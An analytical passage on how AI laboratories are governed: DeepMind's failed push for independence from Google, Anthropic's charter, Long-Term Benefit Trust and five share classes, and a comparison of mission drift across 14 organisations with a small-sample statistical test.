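OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to DeepMind, the laboratory Google bought in 2014. In 2020 seven people left OpenAI and went on to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. DeepMind and Anthropic were companies from the start and never held assets for the public, as a charity does. This section covers them because their founders faced the same problem as OpenAI's and tried other designs. DeepMind's founders sought independence from Google after it had bought the company. Anthropic's founders gave outsiders with no financial stake the right to choose directors.

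Neither company promised the public a share of control. DeepMind's founders thought no single corporation should control the most powerful AI, but they never put this into a public charter. Anthropic's charter commits the company to benefiting humanity but does not specify who should control the technology.

### The ethics board Google promised

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google paid a reported £400 million for it in January 2014. Facebook had also been interested, so the founders had leverage when they asked Google to keep their technology out of military use and set up an ethics board.

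Google never published the ethics board's members or decisions. *1843*, a magazine from the publisher of The Economist, reported in 2019 that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, which gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever it might be created. On paper, this was a much stronger right than an advisory panel has. But like the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, it would matter only once somebody agreed that AGI existed, and no outsider could read or enforce it.

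When Google reorganised under a holding company, Alphabet, in 2015, DeepMind's leaders hoped to become a separate company within the group. They later proposed a legal form that British charities use, with members instead of shareholders. The talks lasted for years. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended them and that Hassabis had told staff in April. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, although the founders had wanted to restrain Google.

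DeepMind's health business had already shown how a parent company can remove a safeguard. In 2016 Suleyman promised that patient data from British hospitals would never be linked to Google accounts or services, and DeepMind appointed independent reviewers to scrutinise the work. In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over the health team, and the review panel closed. Google said that hospitals would keep control of their data, which may well have been true, but the panel was no longer there to check.

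### Why bargaining after a sale is weak

Before the sale, DeepMind's founders could reject Google's offer and negotiate with someone else. Afterwards, Google owned all the shares and chose the directors, so it could block any proposal for independence by not agreeing to it.

DeepMind also had no source of money other than its owner, Alphabet. It spent more than £700 million in 2019 and lost £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. DeepMind reported a profit for 2020, but its £826 million in revenue came from other Alphabet companies.

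The founders could still threaten to leave. Some researchers might have followed them, but the code, the computers and the name would have stayed with Google. Google also had more to lose by 2021, when DeepMind's research was central to its business, than in 2014, when DeepMind was a small laboratory with hardly any revenue. Google could reasonably object that its shareholders had paid for that research and would lose control over the results.

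Trolltech's agreement with KDE avoided these problems. The two signed it ten years before Nokia bought Trolltech, and a separate foundation held the right to enforce it. DeepMind's founders had a contract with their buyer, Google, but no outside body had an interest in enforcing it.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory, which makes the Gemini models. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. DeepMind has shared some of its work, including the predicted structures of more than 200 million proteins, which anyone can download. But its founders' plan to keep AGI out of one corporation's control failed.

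### Anthropic's charter

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October for its stock market listing, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must weigh that purpose, stockholders' returns, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

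The wording has changed substantively once. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the original 2021 charter referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The newer phrase is broader and could cover preventing a disaster as well as making improvements. Neither version mentions concentrated power. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists sharing AI's benefits widely as a goal, but a company can do that while keeping control to itself.

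A public benefit corporation's charter is weak protection on its own. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was founded in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. By May 2024 it had dropped that status, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change became public only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it. xAI didn't need a charity regulator's approval for the change, because its shareholders controlled the company's purpose.

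Anthropic acknowledged part of this weakness in 2023, when it introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a different kind of stockholder. It explained that the public benefit corporation form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the design they drafted as Anthropic's lawyers. It works as follows:

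1. The trust has five seats for trustees, who may have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and the trustees now choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew.
2. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.
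3. The trust's power grew in stages. It could first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.
4. Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions. They can also ask for information, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets.
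5. The trustees and stockholders can change the arrangement together. Until the trust gained its board majority, the trustees and directors could do so too. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, and the size of that supermajority rose over time.

The trust is a self-perpetuating body, so it could develop the habits that Michels expected of such bodies. Its trustees have no shares to protect, but they answer to few people. According to Morley and colleagues, the company that the trust oversees can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, answers to two public officials, both of them attorneys general.

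The stockholders' power to act alone drew the most criticism. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic defended the power on the grounds that the trust was an experiment and might need repair. That is a fair reason for allowing amendments but a weaker one for keeping the required majority secret, since outsiders could not tell whether a few large investors could meet it.

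### Three years to a majority

Anthropic described the trust in September 2023, but filling the board took until April 2026.

| Date | Change | Trust's directors among those in office |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, a software executive, joins | 1 of 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 of 5 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins | 3 of 6 |
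| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug maker Novartis, joins | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 |

The trust's directors became a majority of Anthropic's board a year before the four-year deadline. But by then investors' valuation of the company had already grown about 95-fold, from about $4 billion when it created the trust to $380 billion in February 2026.

They lost that majority within weeks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the trust had still not replaced Kreps in October, and that the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the directors had split by who elected them, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, would have decided the matter. There is no evidence that this happened, but the trustees could have prevented the possibility by filling one seat.

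The trust was also slow to replace its members. Two of the first five, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, had left by April 2024, and no new trustee joined until June 2025. By October 2026 one seat was empty, and the only original trustee left was the chairman, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other three trustees as Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

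These people are experienced but, unlike Christiano, none of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This matters because Anthropic had said the trust would mainly deal with extreme risks, such as releasing a dangerous model too early.

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus kept the trust but added another source of control. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* had reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve voting control for the founders. The prospectus divides ownership and votes among five classes of stock.

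| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
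| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the other three are elected by general vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, kept this structure.

If a pension fund proposed that Anthropic publish a list of its military customers, four of the seven founders could block it. A majority of the founders directs the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes, so the proposal would fail with 49.9% even if every Class A share supported it.

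If the founders could not form a majority, Class F votes would generally split in the same proportion as Class A votes. A proposal backed by 60% of Class A votes would then get 60% of the total vote (0.6 × 49.9% from Class A plus 0.6 × 50.1% from Class F) and pass.

Suppose a director elected by the trust votes to delay a new model, and the founders want to remove that director for it. Class F and Class A have no vote on the removal, so the founders' 50.1% does not help them if the trustees support the director. On a full board, the trust's four directors could also uphold the delay against the other three.

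The founders and employees together can still overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. In June, before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported a warning in a law paper that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Outside investors have since lost much of that power, because they cannot assemble a supermajority of the general vote if the holders of 50.1% oppose them.

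Employees' votes are therefore valuable. Anthropic's staff have a formal vote on some questions, which OpenAI's staff lacked when they helped to reverse Altman's dismissal in 2023. However, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. Even someone who left for another laboratory because of safety concerns would lose their vote.

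Class F ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have been at the company for 90 days in a row. The general vote would then pass to ordinary shareholders, but the trust would still choose most directors, and its Class T share has no end date. The directors would also be split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A hostile buyer would need several years of elections to replace them all.

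Both the founders and the trust's directors would have to agree to a sale of Anthropic, as long as neither side overrules the other. Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger and stockholders to vote for it. The trust's four directors can block board approval, and the founders' majority can block the stockholder vote.

### The case for the design and the case against it

Anthropic argues that its business can harm people who never deal with the company. Unlike customers, who can bargain over the price of Claude, these people cannot charge Anthropic for the risk of a national security disaster. Because ordinary corporate law gives directors strong incentives to favour stockholders, Anthropic says that someone without shares should choose most of the directors. It also argues that it needs commercial success, because it can influence other laboratories only if it builds leading models.

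The argument for the founders' share is different. Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. They have worked together for years, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. Without Class F, they would lose most of their influence as they gave shares away, and investors with no interest in the mission would gain it. The seven founders also have to persuade one another, a check Musk doesn't face at SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in his hands.

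The obvious objection is that Anthropic has put one of the world's most powerful technologies under a small group of friends and relatives. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, are two of the seven founders. Each founder owned about 240 million shares when Anthropic filed for its IPO. Together they held about a tenth of the company but got just over half of the general vote. Two charities have also given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote their shares. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepted that the structure could protect long-term research from investors, but pointed out that neither buying shares nor paying for Claude gives outsiders much say.

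The trust limits this power but does not remove it. Trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on its nominating committee, which gets notice before the trustees appoint a new trustee. The committee cannot veto the appointment, but the trustees have to work with the people they are meant to oversee.

Critics also complained about the trust's secrecy. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, called it opaque because Anthropic had not disclosed the trust's rules. Four days later, after three years of such criticism, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with the prospectus, as securities law required.

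### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it had estimated the day before (Anthropic, 2026). The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, and the sale of 1.127 billion shares closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, privately bought another $26 billion of stock, all of it non-voting Class N. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's proceeds after costs at about $117 billion, Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Google, which refused to give DeepMind independence, therefore owns a large part of a competing laboratory in which it has no general vote.

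These companies have other ways to apply pressure, because most of them also sell Anthropic chips or computing. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the agreement. Google can make some of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. As Zinner points out, the existence of such rights does not show that anyone has used them against Anthropic. But Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and the proceeds of the listing would cover only 13% of that. Pfeffer and Salancik's approach would be to examine those contracts before the share register.

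Anthropic depends less on any one customer, judging by the available figures. In August 2025 VentureBeat reported that two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, together supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on the governance structure. Public shareholders cannot vote the founders out, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price would make raising money more expensive and reduce the value of employees' stock. Since employees help decide whether to overrule the trust, investors could influence that decision without a vote on it.

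### Pressure from the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of the company's products in defence work.

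Anthropic challenged two Pentagon supply chain risk designations in court under two different laws, with opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

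The contract's full value equals only 1.2% of Anthropic's $16.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026. A private customer of that size could only have threatened to leave, but the government could also discourage other companies from buying. The share of income from the largest payer explains much about Mozilla, but it is a poor measure of the influence of a customer that can use the law as well as its budget.

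Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will give up some money and accept considerable legal risk for a principle. It is harder to say whether the refusal was right. Mass surveillance with AI would concentrate power in the state, which supports Anthropic's position. The government's supporters argue that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a technology, and that a company controlled by seven founders has no mandate to overrule them.

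Anthropic has been less firm about slowing down. In 2023 it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company would leave less careful developers in the lead. Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic treats slowing the development of frontier models as something the whole industry must do. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly when they decided to seek investors in 2017.

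Dropping the promise is the clearest sign of drift in Anthropic's record, because the company removed a limit on its own conduct as the stakes rose. Its purpose did not change, however, and its charter had never mentioned a pause. The founders have more formal control after the listing than before, and investors have not captured the company. The trust has not yet publicly opposed the founders.

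## Which charters, funding sources and governance rules went with drift

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic used three different legal structures, and each lost or dropped a safeguard that its founders had wanted. Comparing only these three cannot show whether structure mattered, because all of them needed large sums from investors. Most of the older organisations had no investors, so they make a useful comparison.

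### The coding rule

An organisation counts as drifted if, by December 2026, it had undergone mission drift or lost control of a main part of its work through capture. Blocked attempts and losses of users do not count. An asterisk marks an outcome that another person could reasonably code the other way.

"Investors' capital" means money from people who expect a share of the profits, so it excludes Mozilla's search royalties and Signal's interest-free loan. A payer counts as a rival if it competes with the organisation or is one of the interests the founders wanted to restrain.

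| Organisation | Who can amend the purpose | Largest payer's share (rival?) | Needs investors' capital | Who picks the board | Can the owner sell the main asset? | Can users fork? | Outside enforcer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Software Foundation | Board | Small (no) | No | Voting members, including directors | Yes, but contracts bind the buyer | Yes | Attorney general, contributors | Kept |
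| IETF | Participants | Internet Society, about half or more (no) | No | Volunteers drawn by lot | Little to sell | Hardly | Attorney general, through the Internet Society | Kept |
| W3C | Members and directors | Small (some are) | No | Mostly members | Little to sell | Yes | Attorney general since 2023 | Drifted* |
| ICANN | Board and Empowered Community | Verisign, over 25% (no) | No | Nominating committee and user and industry groups | With community approval | Hardly | Attorney general, Empowered Community | Kept* |
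| Internet Society (.org) | Trustees | Its own registry, 88% (no) | No | Chapters, member organisations, IETF | With ICANN's approval | No | Attorneys general, ICANN | Kept* |
| Apache | Board or members | About 6%, perhaps 39% in 2026 (no) | No | Individual members | Trademarks only | Yes | Attorney general | Kept |
| Linux Foundation | Board | Unknown | No | Mostly member companies | Some project names | Yes | Members | Kept |
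| Mozilla | Board, within charity law | Google, most of the 76% from royalties (yes) | No | Sitting board | Within charity law | Yes | Attorney general | Kept* |
| Wikimedia | Trustees | Small (no) | No | Volunteers and sitting board | Name only | Yes | Attorney general | Kept |
| Signal | Acton, with the board | Unknown, under 25% (unknown) | No | Acton | Within charity law | Code only | Attorney general | Kept |
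| Bluesky | Directors and shareholders | Not published | Yes | Shareholders | Yes | Partly | Shareholders | Kept* |
| OpenAI | Company, with the Foundation's approval | Not published | Yes | OpenAI Foundation | With the Foundation's approval | No | Two attorneys general | Drifted |
| DeepMind | Google | Alphabet, all of 2020 revenue (yes) | Yes | Google | Founders already sold it | No | None | Drifted* |
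| Anthropic | Directors and stockholders | Under 25% in 2025 (partly) | Yes | Trust elects a majority | With the founders' votes | No | Stockholders | Drifted* |

Half of the outcomes are disputed. W3C lost control of HTML but still controls other standards. ICANN abolished public elections but kept internet names and addresses in one system. The Internet Society's trustees agreed to sell .org, and only ICANN's refusal stopped the sale. Mozilla closed its advocacy team but still makes an independent browser. Bluesky has had outside investors only since 2023, so it has had little time to drift. DeepMind never had a public charter to depart from. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, but its charter had never mentioned a pause.

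The table leaves out four organisations from earlier sections. AFRINIC is still under a receiver's supervision, Mastodon has not finished its new structure, and nobody had settled who owned Ruby Central's repositories. The WordPress Foundation gave Automattic its exclusive licence at the start, so it had no earlier independence to lose.

### Investors' capital

Three of the four organisations that needed investors drifted, compared with one of the ten that didn't need them. The order of events at OpenAI also fits this pattern, since it accepted investors in 2019, before it built its first product in 2020.

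W3C is the strongest counterexample, since it had no investors but still lost control of HTML to the browser makers.

Anthropic's finances make the link harder to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. But *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that it had $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, more than three times that cash. Anthropic signed those leases because it wanted to keep building leading models. Companies partly choose how much capital they need, and founders who already put growth first are more likely to choose plans that need a lot of it. Some of the apparent effect of investors may therefore come from the founders' own ambitions.

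### The largest payer

Organisations that depended on one source of income drifted about as often as those that did not. Of the four that got about half or more of their income from a single source, only DeepMind drifted (25%). Of the seven whose largest source provided a smaller share, W3C and Anthropic drifted (29%). The other three organisations do not publish enough to show how much of their income comes from their largest source.

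Mozilla is the strongest evidence that a rival's money is not enough by itself to cause drift. Google has paid most of Mozilla's bills for about 20 years, yet Firefox still blocks some of Google's trackers. DeepMind seems to be evidence that funding does cause drift, but Alphabet owned DeepMind as well as funding it, so the funding alone may not explain what happened. Rivals had the most influence when they controlled something that money could not quickly replace. For example, Microsoft ran the computers that OpenAI depended on in 2023, and browser makers decided which web standards took effect.

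### Boards and outside enforcers

In six of the organisations, members, participants or affiliated groups choose most of the leadership, and five of the six kept their missions. Elections are only part of the reason. The Internet Society's trustees answered to chapters and member organisations but agreed to sell .org without consulting either group. Mozilla's board has chosen its own new members since 2003, yet the organisation still does most of what it set out to do.

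The power to amend the purpose made little difference, because none of the four organisations that drifted had to rewrite its stated purpose. OpenAI, for example, moved its work into a company in 2019 and said its mission was the same.

Attorneys general supervise ten of the 14 organisations, and two of those ten drifted, including W3C, which lost HTML before it became a charity. Two of the other four also drifted. Officials had the most effect when somebody needed their approval for a deal. California's letter helped to stop the sale of .org, and Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that California and Delaware won in OpenAI's restructuring. Gradual change gives officials no deal to block, and OpenAI spent years selling products and licensing technology to Microsoft before either state intervened.

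Shareholders are less able than an attorney general to hold a company to its purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation over its purpose. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Many funds could afford that, but courts generally defer to directors on how to balance profit and purpose.

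According to the chapter, Anthropic's trust has a similar problem. The trust agreement lets the company and certain stockholders sue the trustees. Stockholders might sue a disloyal trustee who damaged the company, but they have little reason to sue a lax one who permits an unsafe but profitable strategy.

### Forks and sales

Users can fork the main work of six of the fourteen organisations, and five of those six kept their missions. The exception is W3C, where the companies that forked HTML were the browser makers it might have restrained. Five of the other eight organisations also kept their missions.

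The three organisations that drifted without offering a fork are the AI laboratories. All four organisations with investors lack a complete fork, so we cannot use these cases to separate the effect of capital from the effect of having no fork. Publishing an AI model would not provide a complete fork, because users could copy the model but would still need enormous computing power to build the next one.

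Owners who could sell usually did not. Mozilla and Signal have kept their main assets, but DeepMind's founders sold the company and the Internet Society tried to sell .org.

### Precise and broad wording

Organisations abandoned even precisely worded promises. Redis broke its promise to keep the BSD licence, Mozilla deleted its promise never to sell users' data, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. OpenAI's 2026 principles left out its earlier pledge to help a rival.

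The promises that held best were legally binding, and someone outside the organisation wanted to enforce them. The GPL binds everyone who distributes a program licensed under it, and Trolltech's agreement with KDE bound every later owner of Qt. Contracts did not protect a promise when both parties wanted to change it. The .org price cap and OpenAI's profit caps were exact figures in contracts, but the parties removed them, and registry customers and the public had no vote.

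Enforcement can also make an organisation promise less. According to the campaigners at Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's main safety framework provides for outside groups to test its models. In May 2026 OpenAI published another framework to comply with California and European rules, and it can be penalised under California law for breaking it. In this one, OpenAI commits only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. The campaigners call it a watered-down version. However, lawyers have good reason to prefer cautious wording when a breach is punishable, so the weaker text does not prove that OpenAI plans to do less testing.

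The IETF and Apache kept their missions despite vague terms such as "decentralized control" and "public good", so broad wording did not lead to drift by itself. But vagueness makes drift harder to prove, because a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity can fit almost any business decision. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that Anthropic's listing documents gave it "wiggle room" on that purpose. An organisation with such a broad purpose may therefore look more faithful to it than it is.

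### When staff and investors stood to lose money

Legal control was tested hardest at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman but could not keep him out. Employees and investors stood to lose a great deal from the dismissal, and OpenAI could not function without the people who opposed it. ICANN's refusal to approve the .org sale held, even though Ethos Capital's investors lost a promising deal, because those investors had no hold over ICANN.

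The Harvard chapter offers an explanation. It starts from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who described how a company can lose its social commitments even if most shareholders support them:

1. A bidder offers to buy the company at a high price, planning to raise profits by dropping a costly commitment.
2. Each small shareholder might prefer to keep the commitment, but knows that one decision to sell will hardly affect the result, and so takes the money.
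3. Directors who want to stay in control drop the commitment themselves before a bidder arrives.

Hart and Zingales called this "amoral drift". Their remedies reduce shareholders' power, for example by giving some shares extra votes. The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic followed this reasoning and guarded against the wrong people. Start-ups have little cash, so they pay scarce engineers and computing suppliers partly in shares. Employees on ordinary salaries tend to dislike risky strategies because they could lose their jobs if the strategy fails. Skilled AI developers can easily find other work, and their shares give them a reason to accept the risk. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" because they want profits, as shareholders do, but can also cripple the company by leaving.

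The argument fits OpenAI's crisis well, though the chapter labels its account of the board's miscalculation as speculation. It fits the other cases less closely. Browser makers took HTML from W3C without owning shares in it, which suggests control of an essential resource can be enough. The Internet Society's trustees tried to sell .org although they had no shares to profit from. Anthropic's employees, Amazon and Google all hold valuable stock in the company, but it still refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. That refusal directly risked only a small part of its revenue, so it was a milder test than OpenAI's.

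Anthropic has since given its employees a formal role in choosing the board. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch, the trust must designate one of its four directors. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's decision to appoint that director, or to remove them without alleging misconduct, and put it to a staff vote. By the Harvard chapter's reasoning, the vote is risky because employees' wealth depends on the share price. But employees who joined for safety reasons might use the vote, which is still untested, to protect the mission.

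The chapter suggests paying staff more shares when a company meets safety goals and fewer after accidents. It also discusses bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. It acknowledges that somebody must measure safety, that the usual three-year pay period is too short for some dangers, and that few investors would buy such debt.

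Other legal scholars want to restrict the people in charge more directly. Roberto Tallarita, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, argued that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain both investors and executives, according to Board Agenda. Fan and Nguyen proposed a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. OpenAI's Foundation has a similar committee, which has delayed models but did not prevent the Hugging Face incident.

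### The AI Now report

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lévesque finds that all three, despite their different structures, settle conflicts between mission and profit in favour of their financial interests. She attributes this to the cost of training and running AI systems, which keeps companies raising money. The report's announcement, *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), adds that stock market listings will weaken companies' incentives to put the mission first, but also open new routes for activist shareholders.

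The 14 cases support Lévesque's conclusion about AI laboratories, since all three laboratories count as drifted. They give less support to the wider conclusion that structure makes no difference. Lévesque chose three companies that needed investors, so her comparison cannot show how a charity or a trust would perform without that pressure. The Free Software Foundation and Wikimedia suggest that a nonprofit structure can work well when costs are low.

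Structure also made some difference among the three laboratories. California and Delaware could demand changes at OpenAI because it began as a charity, but no public official had the same power over DeepMind's independence. Anthropic's refusal in its dispute with the Pentagon shows that commercial pressure does not always prevail. But because its founders already led the company, the refusal is better evidence of their views than of the trust's influence.

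Her point about activist shareholders applies only weakly to Anthropic. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning in its prospectus that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. They can still sue, and they get the disclosures that securities law requires.

### A statistical test on 14 cases

The link between investors' capital and drift is the strongest pattern in the comparison. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the probability that a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance.

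| | Drifted | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed investors | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Did not need investors | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 4 | 10 | 14 |

If investors had nothing to do with drift, the four organisations that drifted would be a random selection from the 14. There are 1,001 ways to choose four from 14. Three of the four need investors in 40 of those selections (4 × 10), and all four do in one. The observed split was three of four, and only four of four is less likely, so the probability of a split at least this unlikely is 41 ÷ 1,001, or 4.1%. Researchers often treat anything under 5% as statistically significant.

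That result depends on disputed judgments. If Anthropic counts as having kept its mission, the probability rises to 18%. If Mozilla also counts as having drifted, it rises to 52%, which is no evidence of a link.

| Change to the coding | Drifted with investors | Drifted without | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 4 | 1 of 10 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic kept its mission | 2 of 4 | 1 of 10 | 18% |
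| Anthropic kept its mission, Mozilla drifted | 2 of 4 | 2 of 10 | 52% |
| W3C kept its mission | 3 of 4 | 0 of 10 | 1.1% |
| Signal's loan counts as investors' capital | 3 of 5 | 1 of 9 | 9.5% |
| The three AI laboratories count as one case | 1 of 2 | 1 of 10 | 32% |

The AI laboratories could be treated as one case because the test assumes that cases are independent. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind, and Google owns DeepMind and part of Anthropic. A single cause, such as the race to build better models, may explain the outcomes at all three.

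The comparison also covers seven features, which makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. If the features were unrelated and each had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance for at least one would be about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷).

Survivor bias is harder to correct. The 14 organisations are famous, and the sample omits groups that failed early or stayed obscure. If three little-known small companies had taken investors' money and kept their missions, adding them would lower the drift rate among organisations with investors from three in four to three in seven and raise the probability of getting the pattern by chance to 25%. Adding forgotten charities would also weaken the pattern if many had drifted, but strengthen it if they had kept their missions.

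Knowing the outcomes can also influence how a researcher codes the features. Signal's $105 million loan might have looked more like outside capital if Signal had started selling advertisements. A fairer study would fix the coding rules in advance and give early documents to two coders who did not know what happened later. Such coders would be hard to find for organisations as well known as OpenAI and Wikipedia.

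### Evidence from other industries

Larger samples exist outside technology. Many Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, belong to foundations that have no owners. In a 2018 study, Steen Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer than other Danish firms.

Henry Hansmann, who developed the theory of contract failure, and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned companies using data from 2003 to 2008. They measured how separate each foundation was from its company, for example in board membership. Companies that were more separate from their foundations performed better financially. OpenAI has little of this separation because its foundation and company boards share most of their members.

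The Danish evidence is a poor guide to AI laboratories. Most of the companies are established businesses that can pay for their own growth. The researchers measured profits and stability, which an organisation can have while neglecting its purpose. Founders who chose separate boards may also have run better companies for other reasons. The Harvard chapter uses this research to question whether Anthropic's trustees will come to think like owners, because they serve one-year terms and two left early. But the terms are renewable, so trustees can stay long enough to start thinking that way.

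The law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter are more pessimistic. In an abstract published by LexBlog, they argue that only one company before OpenAI and Anthropic had let self-appointed guardians of a mission overrule its investors. They say the guardians at that company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, then owned by Unilever, harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. Some Danish foundations also control listed companies with many outside investors, but they own large stakes in those companies and so share the cost of their decisions. Anthropic's trustees do not share that cost, so Ben & Jerry's is a more relevant comparison for them.

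In a 2014 study, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 American hospitals before and after they became for-profit between 2003 and 2010, and matched them with 631 similar hospitals that did not convert. They found that profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 at the others. The converted hospitals' death rates did not worsen relative to the others, and their share of poor patients did not fall.

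Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan found worse results in an earlier study, published in 2002. Staffing fell and more patients died in the first two years after a conversion, though quality then mostly recovered. The two studies covered different periods, so both may be right.

Hospitals are a poor model for a technology organisation with an anti-concentration mission. Insurers and regulators collect data on hospital death rates, but nobody collects a comparable measure of how widely OpenAI shares power. A hospital can also treat its patients just as well after becoming for-profit, but if a charity's purpose is to keep a technology out of private control, the conversion may itself defeat that purpose.

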